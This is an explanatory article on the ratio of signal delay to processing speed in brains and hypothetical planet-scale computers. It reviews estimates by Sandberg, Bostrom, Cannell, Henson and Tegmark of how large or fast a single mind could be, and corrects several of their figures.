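# Signal delay and processing speed in brains and planet-scale computers

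## Signal delay, processing time and the ratio between them

The delay ratio, also called the latency-to-processing-speed ratio, is the time a signal needs to cross an information-processing system divided by the time one basic processing step takes. It matters in both brains and computers because their parts keep working while signals travel between them. If a signal crosses in about one step, each part's information about the others is never far out of date, but if crossing takes millions of steps, each part does a lot of work before anything arrives from the far side. Chip designers have had to account for this since the last century, and the ratio also appears in more speculative work on how large or fast a single mind could be.

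The tick is the duration of the basic step. In a brain, it might be the duration of one nerve impulse. In a chip, it might be one clock cycle, and in a language model, the time taken to produce one token, the word or piece of a word that the model adds to its output at each step. These ticks differ enormously in length, and much of the disagreement about large minds is over which one to use in the calculation.

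### How a neuron signals

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects input on branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along a single long fibre, the axon. Its signal is the spike, a voltage pulse that lasts 1–2 milliseconds, according to *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues. At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a synapse, the junction with the next neuron, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that lets a small current into the receiving cell.

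The conduction velocity, the speed of an impulse along an axon, depends on the axon's thickness and on whether it has a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator. Bare axons conduct at roughly 0.5 to 10 metres per second, and the fastest insulated ones at 120 metres per second or a little more. An impulse at 100 metres per second covers 10 centimetres, about the scale of a human brain, in 1 millisecond. At 1 metre per second, the same trip takes 100 milliseconds.

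The receiving neuron has a timescale of its own. A common simplification, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats the cell as a leaky store of electric charge. *Cell-type-specific firing patterns in a V1 cortical column model*, a simulation of a small patch of visual cortex, uses it in this form:

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V_rest) + I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, V_rest is the value it settles at without input, and I is the current coming in through the synapses. C is the membrane's capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), and g is its leak conductance (how easily charge escapes). When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires a spike, V drops back to V_rest, and the cell cannot fire again for a short refractory period.

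The membrane time constant, or neuronal time constant, is C divided by g, and it is roughly how long the membrane holds the effect of an input. Once input stops, the voltage's distance from rest falls to about 37% of its starting value after one time constant and about 5% after three. *Emergence of Irregular Activity in Networks of Strongly Coupled Conductance-Based Neurons* gives a typical range of 10–30 milliseconds for weakly coupled neurons, and a shorter effective value as more input arrives. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a first input still has about 90% of its effect when a second arrives 2 milliseconds later, so the two add up almost fully. If the second arrives 60 milliseconds later, the effect of the first has nearly gone.

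A neuron's tick can be defined in at least two ways, as the duration of a spike (about a millisecond) or as the time constant (10–30 milliseconds). Using the time constant lowers the same brain's delay ratio by a factor of ten or more.

### How a computer signals

An electronic clock keeps a chip's circuits in step, and each beat is called a clock cycle. A 2 GHz chip completes two billion cycles a second, so each lasts half a nanosecond. Light in a vacuum travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, or 15 centimetres per cycle. Signals on a chip's wires are slower. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post on the physics of enormous computers, assumes they travel at a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a signal covers about 1.5 centimetres per cycle, roughly the width of a chip.

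Signals between distant machines nearly always travel as light in glass fibre. Glass slows light to about two-thirds of its vacuum speed, which Brodsky (2025), in *It's Time To Learn About Latency*, gives as 203,000 kilometres per second. Most people round this to 200,000, which works out to a delay of 5 microseconds per kilometre. *Propagation Delay* (Leinen, 2006) lists delays from 5 nanoseconds for a metre of fibre to 50 milliseconds for 10,000 kilometres.

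Those are one-way delays, the time a signal takes to get from one part of a system to another. A round trip takes twice as long. Writers on large minds often don't say which they mean. The one-way delay is the relevant one if a distant part only passes results forward. If a part has to request something and wait for the answer, the round trip is what matters, and any limit on the size of the system shrinks by half.

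Delay also differs from bandwidth, which is how much data a link carries per second. Suppose one machine sends a gigabyte to another a kilometre away over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second. The first bit arrives after 5 microseconds. The last arrives about 80 milliseconds later, because the sender needs that long to put eight billion bits onto the fibre. Network engineers call this the serialization delay. Doubling the bandwidth cuts the 80 milliseconds to 40 but leaves the 5 microseconds unchanged. Routers and switches also add processing time. On long paths without congestion, Leinen notes, propagation is usually the largest component, whereas inside one building the other components can easily outweigh it. A saying attributed to David Clark, one of the Internet's early architects, holds that "Bandwidth problems can be cured with money", but that delay is harder to fix because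 the speed of light can't be increased.

### The delay ratio

Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, wrote the ratio down in a review of what physics permits for "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a planet or larger. His equation is

S = length / (signal speed × tick)

The length is the characteristic size of the system. Dividing it by the speed gives the one-way delay, and dividing that delay by the tick gives S, a dimensionless count of ticks. Sandberg interprets S as a measure of subjective delay, since a higher S means that more steps pass inside the system before information arrives from elsewhere in it.

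Sandberg calculated that a human brain, with a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a tick of 1 millisecond, has an S of about 1. He put a 1999 microprocessor between 0.001 and 0.01, and the Internet at about 3, "slightly higher than the human mind". He gives the Internet a size of a million metres and signals close to the speed of light, which makes the delay about 3 milliseconds, so S is 3 only if the tick is about 1 millisecond, the value he used for neurons. He also mentions intercontinental delays of hundreds of milliseconds, which would need a longer tick to give the same S. If the tick is instead a clock cycle of a 1999 processor, a nanosecond or two, S for the same network is in the millions. He does not state which tick he used for the Internet, so a reader could easily miss that the 3 depends on it.

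For example, if a building 1 kilometre long has a 2 GHz chip at each end and fibre between them, the one-way delay is 5 microseconds. Each chip completes a cycle every half a nanosecond, so 10,000 cycles pass before a bit from one end reaches the other, and S is 10,000. A chip that requests a value from the far end and can do nothing without it waits 20,000 cycles for the round trip.

The importance of that loss depends on how often it happens. The exchange interval is the time a part can usefully work before it needs something from a distant part. If each chip needs something from the far end on every cycle, it is idle almost all the time. If it needs something only once every 50 milliseconds, the 10-microsecond round trip takes up 0.02% of its time. The delay ratio is 10,000 in both cases because its formula does not include the exchange interval.

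The ratio does depend on the tick. Suppose the chips in the building together run a language model that produces 50 tokens a second. If the tick is the time taken to produce one token, 20 milliseconds, the ratio for the same building and cabling is 0.00025.

A ratio of signal delay to processing time near 1 suggests a different kind of system from a ratio of 100 million, which is the figure for 10,000 kilometres of fibre and a 2 GHz clock. If each tick lasted one second, a signal would take about one second to cross the first system and a little over three years to cross the second. In the first, any part can use any other part's latest result at almost every step, so the whole can work as one closely knit machine. The parts of the second have to work alone for long stretches and send each other finished pieces, much as separate computers do on the Web, or else run far below their full speed.

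Even then, the effect of a given delay depends on what the system is used for. In Sandberg's example, a minute's delay is usually acceptable when delivering an email but not a frame of video.

### Three senses of coherence

People who worry about large minds tend to say that long delays would make them lose coherence. "Coherence" has at least three meanings in this literature, and delay affects each one differently.

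Coherence can mean that the parts of a system operate in step. The circuits of a chip are coherent in this way, and so are groups of neurons whose rhythms line up, which neuroscientists call phase synchrony. A long delay between parts does not by itself put them out of step. Engineers use satellite signals to keep clocks on different continents aligned to well under a microsecond, although a message between those continents takes tens of milliseconds. But the delay does prevent each part from responding to the other's most recent step.

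Or it can mean that the parts share the same information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. A billion copies of one AI program could synchronize their databases from time to time, so that every copy knows whatever any copy learned in the previous hour. The copies would not need to run in step, and a delay of a tenth of a second across the planet would be negligible compared with an hour, though sharing an hour's learning from each of a billion copies would need a great deal of bandwidth.

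In the last sense, the parts form one experience, in which a single subject is aware of what happens in all of them together. The role of delay then depends on one's theory of consciousness. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes two possible requirements based on the integration window, the span of time within which signals count as parts of one mental moment. Under the stricter requirement, called Chord, all the ingredients of an experience must be physically present at one instant within the window, and the places that hold them must be able to influence each other before the window closes. Under the looser one, called Arpeggio, each ingredient need only occur at some point in the window, like the notes of a chord played one after another. A large, slow network could meet the looser requirement but fail the stricter one.

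Any of the three meanings can hold without the others, as the clocks and the copies show, but some authors link them. Bennett's *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026) reviews neurophysiological evidence which, on his reading, suggests that consciousness depends on phase synchrony and that loss of consciousness accompanies its breakdown. If he is right, brains, at least, must be in step to have a single experience. Evidence from brains cannot settle whether a machine would need the same, and the argument for the stricter requirement rests partly on philosophical premises that others may reject.

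### The question and four answers to it

A computer that spans a continent or the globe has a delay ratio many orders of magnitude above the brain's if its tick is a clock cycle. There is reason to doubt that this means a vast, fast mind would hold together far worse than a brain does, because the comparison treats a clock cycle and a spike as the same amount of thinking. In one cycle a chip might add a pair of numbers, while in one spike a neuron passes on the result of a sum over perhaps thousands of inputs. Bostrom points out that anything a brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred such neural steps in sequence.

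There are four main views on how signal delay limits the size of a mind. The first is that a fast mind must be small. If it needs a delay ratio near 1 to work as a unit, a shorter tick reduces the distance it can span, and *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts that distance at centimetres for a tick of a nanosecond. Bostrom starts from the same physics but emphasises that a machine mind can be far larger than a brain, because light travels more than two million times faster than signals in the fastest axon and so covers far more distance in the same delay. A third view, which Sandberg sketched in 1999, is that long delays matter little if distant parts rarely need to communicate, since fast local modules can do most of the processing while slower, higher levels intervene only occasionally. The fourth view concerns experience specifically and holds that a unified mind must exchange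 signals within a short window, so the signal speed and the length of that window limit its size. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* argues for this, and *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) derives a similar limit from the speed of light.

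## The view that a fast mind must be small

Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and no signal travels faster. If every part of a mind needs fresh results from every other part at almost every step, the mind has to fit within the distance a signal covers in one step, so shorter steps mean a smaller mind. This limit applies to steps of any length, but it requires a mind to be small only if the steps stay at electronic speed, around a nanosecond or less.

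### Sandberg's size limit

In his blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg derives the limit for a sphere of radius R. Two points in the sphere are at most 2R apart, so a signal at the speed of light, c, needs at most 2R/c to get from one to the other. If the tick is t, the delay ratio is 2R / (c × t), and it stays below 1 only if

R < t × c / 2

If a part has to wait for a reply, the limit becomes t × c / 4.

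With a tick of one nanosecond, the radius must stay under 15 centimetres, or under 7.5 centimetres if a reply must arrive within the same tick. With a tick of one femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, the radius must stay under 0.15 microns (Sandberg rounds this to 0.1), so the whole sphere would be smaller than most bacteria. The formula also gives the shortest tick for a given size. A planet with a radius of 6,000 kilometres needs a tick of at least 0.04 seconds, which allows at most 25 ticks a second.

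These figures are for signals between the two most distant points in the sphere. The average delay between two random points is 36R/35c, about half the maximum, so a designer who cares only about the average can nearly double the radius. If signals travel at a tenth of the speed of light, as Sandberg assumes for the wires on a chip, the nanosecond limit drops to 1.5 centimetres.

The choice of 1 as the highest acceptable ratio matters more than either adjustment. Sandberg picks it because familiar systems have ratios near 1. He puts a chip at about 0.3 and the human brain somewhere between 0.1 and 10. That doesn't show that a system with a ratio of 5 or 10 would fail to work as a unit. If 10 is acceptable, the maximum radius for a one-nanosecond tick rises to 1.5 metres. The size limit is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten. But whatever ratio is acceptable, the limit is proportional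 to the tick, so a tick a thousand times shorter makes the maximum size a thousand times smaller.

Designers also have a reason to choose short ticks, which allow more computation in a given volume. A component such as a transistor has to be small enough for a signal to cross it within one tick, or it would not act as a single element. So a component of radius r can't tick faster than c/r times a second. Since about 1/r³ of them fit into a unit of volume, matter working close to this limit performs c/r⁴ computations per second per unit of volume. Halving the size of the components gives sixteen times as much computation from the same space. Tiny components with very short ticks therefore get the most from a given volume, but they also shrink the region that can work as a unit.

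Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 journal paper on the consequences of faster computing, estimates how fast computers could become. Above about 10¹⁵ transitions a second, the energy involved exceeds the strength of chemical bonds and ordinary matter starts to break up. By its estimate, present computers are about 100,000 times slower than that. Signals can speed up far less, because light in glass fibre already travels at around 70% of its speed in a vacuum, so a perfect cable would shorten the delay by only about 30%. If both improve as far as they can, the ratio of signal delay to processing time over any fixed distance will rise about 70,000-fold.

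Heat also limits how large a fast mind can be. A sphere that cools only by radiating from its surface has a maximum radius of 3σT⁴/P, where σ is a physical constant, T is the highest temperature it can withstand and P is its power output per unit of volume. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* uses 100 watts per cubic centimetre for P, roughly the level of a processor. Even at 3,600 kelvin, around the point where molecular matter melts, the maximum radius is only 29 centimetres. At the brain's much lower power density, it is 2 kilometres. Pumping coolant through the sphere allows a larger one, but the pipes take up space, which moves the processors further apart and lengthens the delays.

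### Distances in clock cycles

Existing computers far exceed a ratio of 1 if the tick is a clock cycle. The table assumes a 2 GHz clock and ordinary fibre, so a signal takes 10,000 cycles to travel each kilometre.

| Span | Distance | One-way delay | Delay ratio (cycles) | Cycles for a round trip | One-way delay if a cycle lasted a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack | 2 m | 10 ns | 20 | 40 | 20 seconds |
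| Data centre | 1 km | 5 µs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Continent | 4,000 km | 20 ms | 40 million | 80 million | 1.3 years |
| Far side of the Earth | 20,000 km | 100 ms | 200 million | 400 million | 6.3 years |

These are minimum delays, because they assume straight cables and no time spent in switches. *The Infinite Space Between Words*, a programming blog post that rescales computer delays to human timescales, lists 40 milliseconds between San Francisco and New York. That is 80 million cycles at 2 GHz, the same as the round trip in the table. The post also gives 70 milliseconds as a more realistic figure, which is 140 million cycles.

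By Sandberg's criterion, even a rack is too large to be a unit, since at 2 GHz and fibre speed a ratio of 1 allows a system only 10 centimetres across. Ordinary computers give some reason to doubt that the criterion should be so strict. The same blog post puts one access to main memory at 120 nanoseconds, or 240 cycles at 2 GHz, which is six times the round trip across a rack. A processor often waits that long for data from its own memory, yet people still regard the two as one machine. Caches, which are small, fast stores on the chip, hold the data the processor needs most often, so it doesn't have to wait at every step.

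### Cannell on minds that drift apart

Sandberg's limit concerns coherence, meaning that the parts keep in step. Jacob Cannell's LessWrong essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (2011) focuses more on whether distant minds would keep sharing the same information. He measures delays against the speed of thought, and for humans he uses a time step of about a millisecond, the shortest time between a neuron's spikes.

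On today's networks, a message takes 200 to 300 milliseconds to reach someone on the other side of the world, so the ratio of the delay to one millisecond is a few hundred, which Cannell writes as 10². For most of history, long-distance messages took months. A month is 2.6 billion milliseconds, so the ratio was above 10⁹. Cannell argues that at such ratios, new ideas and small changes to old beliefs arise within each group much faster than they can reach other groups. Cultures then split, and dialects become separate languages. His main example is the Indo-European family, which he estimates took five to six thousand years to spread over Eurasia from a single ancestral language. He thinks the trend is now towards convergence, though he says this is hard to measure.

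A brain goes through about 1,000 of its millisecond ticks in a second, and Cannell supposes that a machine built on similar principles could do a second's worth of human thought in 1,000 clock cycles. At a billion cycles per second, it would think a million times faster than a person and live through a year in about 32 seconds. A message that takes 200 to 300 milliseconds would seem to it to take between two and three and a half days, and the ratio of delay to clock cycle would be 2 or 3 × 10⁸. At a speed-up of a billion, the same message would seem to take six to ten years, and the ratio would be 2 or 3 × 10¹¹. These ratios agree with Cannell's rounded figures of 10⁸ and 10¹¹. If cultures drift apart at the pace of subjective time, the history of the Indo-European languages would fit into about two days at the lower speed-up and three minutes at the higher one.

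He concludes that a strong singleton, a single agent or authority in control of the whole world, would be unlikely or impossible at a billion-fold speed-up. He expects the same of weaker systems such as global governments and modern markets.

Cannell also infers that the core of a mind sped up a billion times would have to fit into a desktop computer's case, with a larger store of knowledge outside it that the core could consult after some delay. Two of the figures he bases this on are ten times too high. He writes that light would seem to such a mind to travel at 300 centimetres per second, but dividing 300,000 kilometres per second by a billion gives 30 centimetres per second. He also writes that light travels 3 centimetres per clock cycle, but with the 100 GHz clock he assumes, it travels only 3 millimetres.

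The correction makes his argument stronger. Light takes a nanosecond to cross a case 30 centimetres long, which is a second to a mind running at this speed. If the longest acceptable delay is a tenth of a subjective second, around the top of Sandberg's range for delays inside a brain, the core can be at most 3 centimetres across.

Memory limits how far this shrinking can go. Cannell assumes a mind takes up 10¹⁴ bytes, and Sandberg's 2018 paper suggests molecular systems could store about one bit per atom. At the density of diamond, 10¹⁴ bytes would fill a sphere with a radius of about 10 microns, which light needs nearly 70 femtoseconds to cross. A sphere that light could cross in a one-femtosecond tick would hold only about 300 megabytes. A mind of the size Cannell assumes therefore could not keep its ratio near 1 at the fastest ticks that ordinary matter allows.

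Cannell's historical evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Delays in his million-fold world would feel like waiting two or three days for a letter, about a tenth of the delay in a world where messages took a month. He compares it to the Roman Empire and to the United States before the Civil War, but each of those had one government over a very large territory, so ratios of this order did not rule out political unity. His prediction about singletons depends instead on the ratio of 10¹¹, with delays of several years, and he gives no historical case of a state that tried to govern under delays that long.

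Both ratios also depend on the assumption that a second of human thought takes 1,000 cycles. If it takes a billion, a 1 GHz machine gives no speed-up, and the ratio for the planet returns to a few hundred.

### Henson's 300-metre community

Keith Henson, an engineer who was active in the space-settlement movement of the 1970s, reached a similar conclusion about uploads, people whose minds have been copied from their brains and run on computers. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (H+ Magazine, 2012), he doubts that a very large collection of computers could "be of one mind" if much of it did not know the current situation. He estimates the brain's clock at about 200 ticks per second, so an upload on 200 MHz hardware would think a million times faster. He then calculates how long a round trip at the speed of light would seem to take. Three of his four figures do not follow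 from his premises.

| Round trip to | Real time | Henson's subjective time | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 3 days | 1.5 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2 months | 1 month |
| Far side of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 2,169 years | 63 years |
| A spacecraft 10 light-years away | 20 years | 20 million years | 20 million years |

The first two figures are twice what they should be, probably because he doubled a delay that already covered both directions. The third is 34 times too high, which doubling alone doesn't explain. It also matters most, because he argues that two thousand years is a long time for a single state to wait for an answer. A 63-year exchange would still make governing very hard, but a state could get an answer within a citizen's lifetime.

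Henson's calculation of a community's maximum size is correct. He assumes people on a telephone call will tolerate a round-trip delay of at most two seconds. At a million-fold speed-up, that is two microseconds, in which light travels 600 metres, so nobody can be more than 300 metres from anyone else. He imagines a sphere 300 metres across in the deep ocean, where cold water would carry off the heat, with a single layer of minds on its surface. Each would occupy a cube 10 centimetres on a side, which gives about 28 million residents. The sphere's surface area is proportional to the square of its diameter, so every further tenfold speed-up cuts the population by a factor of 100, to about 2,800 at a speed-up of 100 million.

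This is compatible with Sandberg's limit, which applies to the size of a single, tightly coupled machine. Henson is asking how far apart separate minds can live and still hold a conversation, which tolerates a delay of 200 of his ticks. His tick is 5 milliseconds in a brain, so 5 nanoseconds in an upload. Under Sandberg's limit, a sphere with that tick and a ratio of 1 could be only 1.5 metres across.

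Henson cites high-speed trading as present-day evidence, quoting a talk by Kevin Slavin about trading firms that were hollowing out buildings in Lower Manhattan to be near the place where the city's main internet cables come in. Firms on Wall Street were eight microseconds behind them, the delay over 1.6 kilometres of fibre. One of Cannell's readers made a related point, that prices change so fast that a trading machine can't usefully communicate with an equally fast one more than a few kilometres away. This is good evidence that competition over speed leads firms to put their machines close together, but weaker evidence that distant systems become separate, since stock exchanges on different continents remain linked despite delays of tens of milliseconds.

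The only exception Henson mentions is if signals could travel faster than light. Several readers of his article suggested using quantum entanglement, in which measurements of separate particles are correlated however far apart they are. Another reader, Howard Landman, explained that this fails because whatever someone does to one particle, the other still gives each result with the same probability, so the person holding it can't read a message.

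### Patience and bandwidth

Cannell used his argument to predict that advanced civilisations would turn inward instead of settling other stars, partly because light-years would seem much longer to fast minds. Readers objected that patience is not tied to thinking speed. One wrote that a machine that does a century's worth of thinking in a day might still care more about tomorrow than people do about the next century. How heavily an agent discounts the future depends more on how long it expects to exist and how far ahead it can predict than on how fast it thinks. Others said an AI could wait for a reply or sleep until it came. Cannell agreed that patience was irrelevant. He said his case against settling space was economic, and that a civilisation can multiply far faster by shrinking its hardware than by sending out ships.

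This is a good objection to predictions about what fast minds would want. It doesn't affect Sandberg's limit, because a processor that needs a value from the far side of the system stays idle until the value arrives, however patient the mind is. One reader's reply to Henson does bear on that limit. The reader observed that Magellan's backers did not sit idle for three years waiting for the ship to return, and that a mind that thinks a thousand times faster could manage a thousand times as many projects. This works if the mind has plenty of separate projects, but not if they are all waiting for the same distant answer.

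The reader who raised the point about patience also accused Cannell of confusing delay with bandwidth. Cannell replied that he had discussed both and that a speed-up makes both worse. He is right, since a link that carries a gigabyte per second seems to carry only a kilobyte per second to a mind sped up a million times. But bandwidth can be increased to compensate, while delay mostly can't be reduced. According to Nielsen's law, a rule of thumb that Sandberg cites in his 2018 paper, users' internet bandwidth grows by about 50% a year. At that pace, it would grow a million-fold in 34 years, enough to offset a million-fold speed-up.

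In one of Cannell's examples, almost all of the delay comes from limited bandwidth. He estimates that sending a whole mind across the Atlantic would take hundreds of thousands of subjective years at a billion-fold speed-up. His inputs, 10¹⁴ bytes and the eight terabits per second that all the transatlantic cables carried in 2011, give 100 seconds, or about 3,200 subjective years. The higher figure is probably left over from an earlier error, since he first wrote that such a mind would live through 30,000 years in a second and corrected this to 30 when a reader noticed. Signal delay adds only a few years to the total, and ten times the cable capacity would reduce the 3,200 years to 320.

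The distinction between delay and bandwidth also weakens Cannell's reading of history. Another of his readers pointed out that messengers in earlier times were expensive and could carry very little, and thought this a much greater handicap than a month's delay. For a fair comparison, the past would have needed armies of people who did nothing but carry messages. If ancient cultures drifted apart mainly because so little information passed between them, fast minds with slow but very high-capacity links might drift much less. A third reader expected fast minds to write longer messages, as people did when letters were slow. No one in the discussion had evidence that separated the effect of delay from that of bandwidth, and there are few historical cases of high capacity combined with long delay.

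A separate objection to the prediction about singletons was that it assumes a lot about how much a singleton relies on communication. If its parts began with the same goals and plan, they could act in agreement for a long time without communicating, though none would know what the others had learned since. Cannell's argument is most convincing for a central authority that has to hear from everyone before it decides.

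A limit on the size of a coordinated group does not limit the total amount of computation either. Tim Freeman, replying to Henson, accepted that organised communities of fast uploads might have to be small. But he argued that if each community produced more than one offshoot, and each offshoot did the same, they would still fill the universe with computers, run by "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

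### The pressure to stay fast

All of these size limits relax if the mind runs more slowly, so the argument needs a reason why it would run fast. Henson's reason is that people find intelligence attractive and that quick thinking is part of it, so uploads would compete to run as fast as their hardware allowed. This is a guess about what uploads would find attractive. Sandberg's 2018 paper gives a better reason. In winner-take-all markets, the agent that reacts first captures most of the gain, so its rivals have a reason to speed up until more speed would cost more than it brings in. This pressure applies to systems with close competitors, and a mind without any could choose its own pace.

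Henson has since become less sure of his conclusion. In *Upload/Download*, Henson (2024) reposted the article to a mailing list and wrote that things might go differently because of Tabby's Star, a star that dims at irregular intervals. Astronomers generally attribute the dimming to dust. In a follow-up message, Henson reasoned that if the cause were a giant data centre, light would take around 2.5 seconds to cross it, and this might indicate the clock rate of whoever was running on it. By his rule for telephone calls, a five-second round trip would have to feel like two seconds, so they would be thinking at about 40% of human speed.

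## The view that a machine mind can be far larger than a brain

The maximum size of a mind grows in proportion to the time each processing step takes, so a machine mind whose steps are as slow as a neuron's could be far larger than a brain. In a millisecond, an impulse in the fastest axons travels 12 centimetres, while light travels 300 kilometres. A machine mind that ran no faster than a person could therefore spread over more than a million times the distance, with no longer signal delays between its parts than in a brain.

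### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists this point among the hardware advantages of digital minds. He supposes that a round trip between any two elements of a system must take less than 10 milliseconds. A biological brain must then be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could fill 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, "about the size of a dwarf planet".

He leaves out the steps, which are as follows. A 10-millisecond round trip allows 5 milliseconds each way, in which an impulse travelling at 120 metres per second covers 0.6 metres. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of 0.113 cubic metres. For the electronic system, an endnote gives the signal speed as 70% of the speed of light, or 210,000 kilometres per second. The signal covers 1,050 kilometres in 5 milliseconds, and a sphere of that diameter has a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres. It would be wider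 than Ceres, the smallest recognised dwarf planet, which is about 940 kilometres across.

Both volumes are right for the speeds he uses. The main text could mislead, because just before the calculation he says that processors can communicate at the full speed of light, which would give 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres, a figure he also includes in the endnote. The lower speed is more realistic, since signals in electrical cables travel at 59–77% of the speed of light, about as fast as in fibre.

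Bostrom's limit of 10 milliseconds is a round number, and real brains don't meet it. A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres, far below the 0.11 cubic metres he allows, but most of its axons conduct much more slowly than 120 metres per second. In his notes, Bostrom gives delays within the central nervous system ranging from under a millisecond to 100 milliseconds. If every axon conducted at 1 metre per second, a brain that met his limit could be only 5 millimetres across. Human minds evidently work with longer delays than he allows, so a machine that tolerated the same delays could be larger than the dwarf-planet-sized one he describes.

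Such a machine would probably use light for its long connections and electronics for the processing. *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018) notes that biological neurons compute very well but communicate slowly. Light is fast but poorly suited to computing, because a neuron has to add up many inputs. Doing that with light would mean storing photons for long periods, and it is difficult to hold them in a compact optical cavity for more than a nanosecond.

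### Minds the size of a planet

In 1999, Sandberg reached a larger figure by starting from the behaviour of the whole mind. He reasoned that the human mind acts as a unit over hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in 100 milliseconds. A human-like mind running at normal speed could therefore be about 30,000 kilometres across, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before delays began to slow it down.

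This is 29 times Bostrom's diameter. Sandberg allows the signal 20 times as long to cross, and the rest of the difference arises because he uses the full speed of light. His limit would be 20,000 kilometres in glass fibre, or 10,000 if a reply had to arrive within the same 100 milliseconds. Both estimates use the same physics, and the uncertainty is in which human delay to match.

His planet with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, which can stay synchronised at 25 ticks a second, falls within this range. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the top firing rate of typical neurons as 100 a second, four times the planet's rate. If signals travelled at fibre speed, the planet would manage about 17 ticks a second, or about 8 if each tick had to include a reply.

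John K. Clark made a similar estimate on a mailing list in 1998. Light travels three million times faster than a nerve signal moving at 100 metres per second, so he scaled up the brain by that factor and got a width of 600 miles. This result implies a starting width of about 32 centimetres, roughly twice that of a real brain. Clark thought people would probably regard anything much larger than 600 miles as a colony of closely cooperating individuals, though he called this a matter of taste.

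Gravity limits solid minds to about the same scale. Sandberg estimated in 1999 that a ball of diamond would start to collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Light would take 65 milliseconds to cross a ball that size. Halving the density doubles the possible radius and quadruples the mass, but also doubles the delay. A mind 30,000 kilometres across would have to be less dense than diamond or consist of separate bodies.

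### Tegmark's count of thoughts

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) argues that a mind's size limits how often it can have a global thought, one that involves the whole system, because information needs time to flow between all the parts. From the time signals take to cross a brain, he infers that people have at most about ten conscious thoughts or perceptions a second. An AI the size of the Earth would also have about ten, and one the size of a galaxy would have one global thought every 100,000 years or so.

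Tegmark's figure of ten experiences a second is about right for an Earth-sized AI if signals travel through fibre, since they take 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the planet. Light on a straight path through the Earth would take only 43. His figure for a galaxy-sized AI, one experience every 100,000 years, is also right, since our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across. But he is mistaken that such an AI could have had no more than about a hundred experiences in the history of the universe. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, which leaves time for about 138,000. By his count, a person has that many in under four hours.

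He also says that a conscious AI the size of a brain could have millions of times more experiences per second than a person, because its signals would travel millions of times faster. This assumes that signal travel is the only limit. If a human experience takes a tenth of a second, an experience three million times shorter would take 33 nanoseconds, or 67 cycles of a 2 GHz chip. The processors might well need longer than that and so limit the rate themselves, so his figures are best read as upper limits.

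Tegmark expects large AIs to have a strong incentive to give each task to the smallest subsystem that can handle it. People do something similar. The blink reflex closes the eye within a tenth of a second, while the neuroscientist Christof Koch estimates that becoming conscious of a complex object takes about a quarter of a second. A very large mind would be unaware of almost everything happening inside it.

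According to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, a conscious system must be highly integrated, and its parts cannot be conscious themselves. Tegmark points out that if many small, fast AIs improved their communications until a single conscious mind emerged, the theory implies that their own experiences would suddenly stop. The theory is disputed, and he accepts that if it is wrong on this point, the large mind and the small ones could be conscious at the same time.

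### Trading speed for size

Sandberg's limit of a few centimetres is consistent with Bostrom's mind the size of a dwarf planet. Both sizes come from multiplying the signal speed by the longest acceptable delay. Sandberg's limit assumes nanosecond ticks, which make the acceptable delay tiny, whereas Bostrom allows a delay roughly as long as a human brain's, so the mind can be huge.

If a mind runs k times faster than a human, a delay seems k times longer to it, so its maximum size shrinks by a factor of k. The table applies this to Bostrom's 5 milliseconds and his signal speed.

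| Speed-up | Longest one-way delay | Largest diameter | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms | 1,050 km | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ m³ |
| 1,000 | 5 µs | 1.05 km | 6.1 × 10⁸ m³ |
| 10,000 | 0.5 µs | 105 m | 610,000 m³ |
| 1 million | 5 ns | 1.05 m | 0.6 m³ |
| 10 million | 0.5 ns | 10.5 cm | 0.6 litres |

The electronic signals travel 1.75 million times faster than those in the fastest axon, and a designer can use that advantage to make a mind faster, larger or both. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person could still have more than 400 times the volume of a human brain. A mind the size of a large data centre could run 1,000 times faster than a person. The figures in the table apply only if the processors can also keep up.

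### Why a mind might run slowly

Heat is the main reason a large mind might run slowly. Bostrom's dwarf planet has a radius of 525 kilometres. Under Sandberg's formula for radiative cooling, it could produce at most 55 watts of heat per cubic metre even at 3,600 kelvin, about 1/260 of the brain's power density.

A computer can be larger if it runs slowly and is reversible, meaning that it erases no information and so has no minimum heat output per step. Sandberg assumes that such a machine's power use falls with the square of its speed, so cutting the speed to about 3% cuts the heat to a thousandth. He applies this to logic built from quantum dots, tiny structures that can store a bit in the arrangement of their electrons. At full speed they produce 61,787 watts per cubic metre, and the largest possible sphere has a radius of 470 metres. At 3% speed, the radius can be 470 kilometres. The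 larger sphere has a billion times the volume and, despite its slower parts, does about 32 million times as much computation per second.

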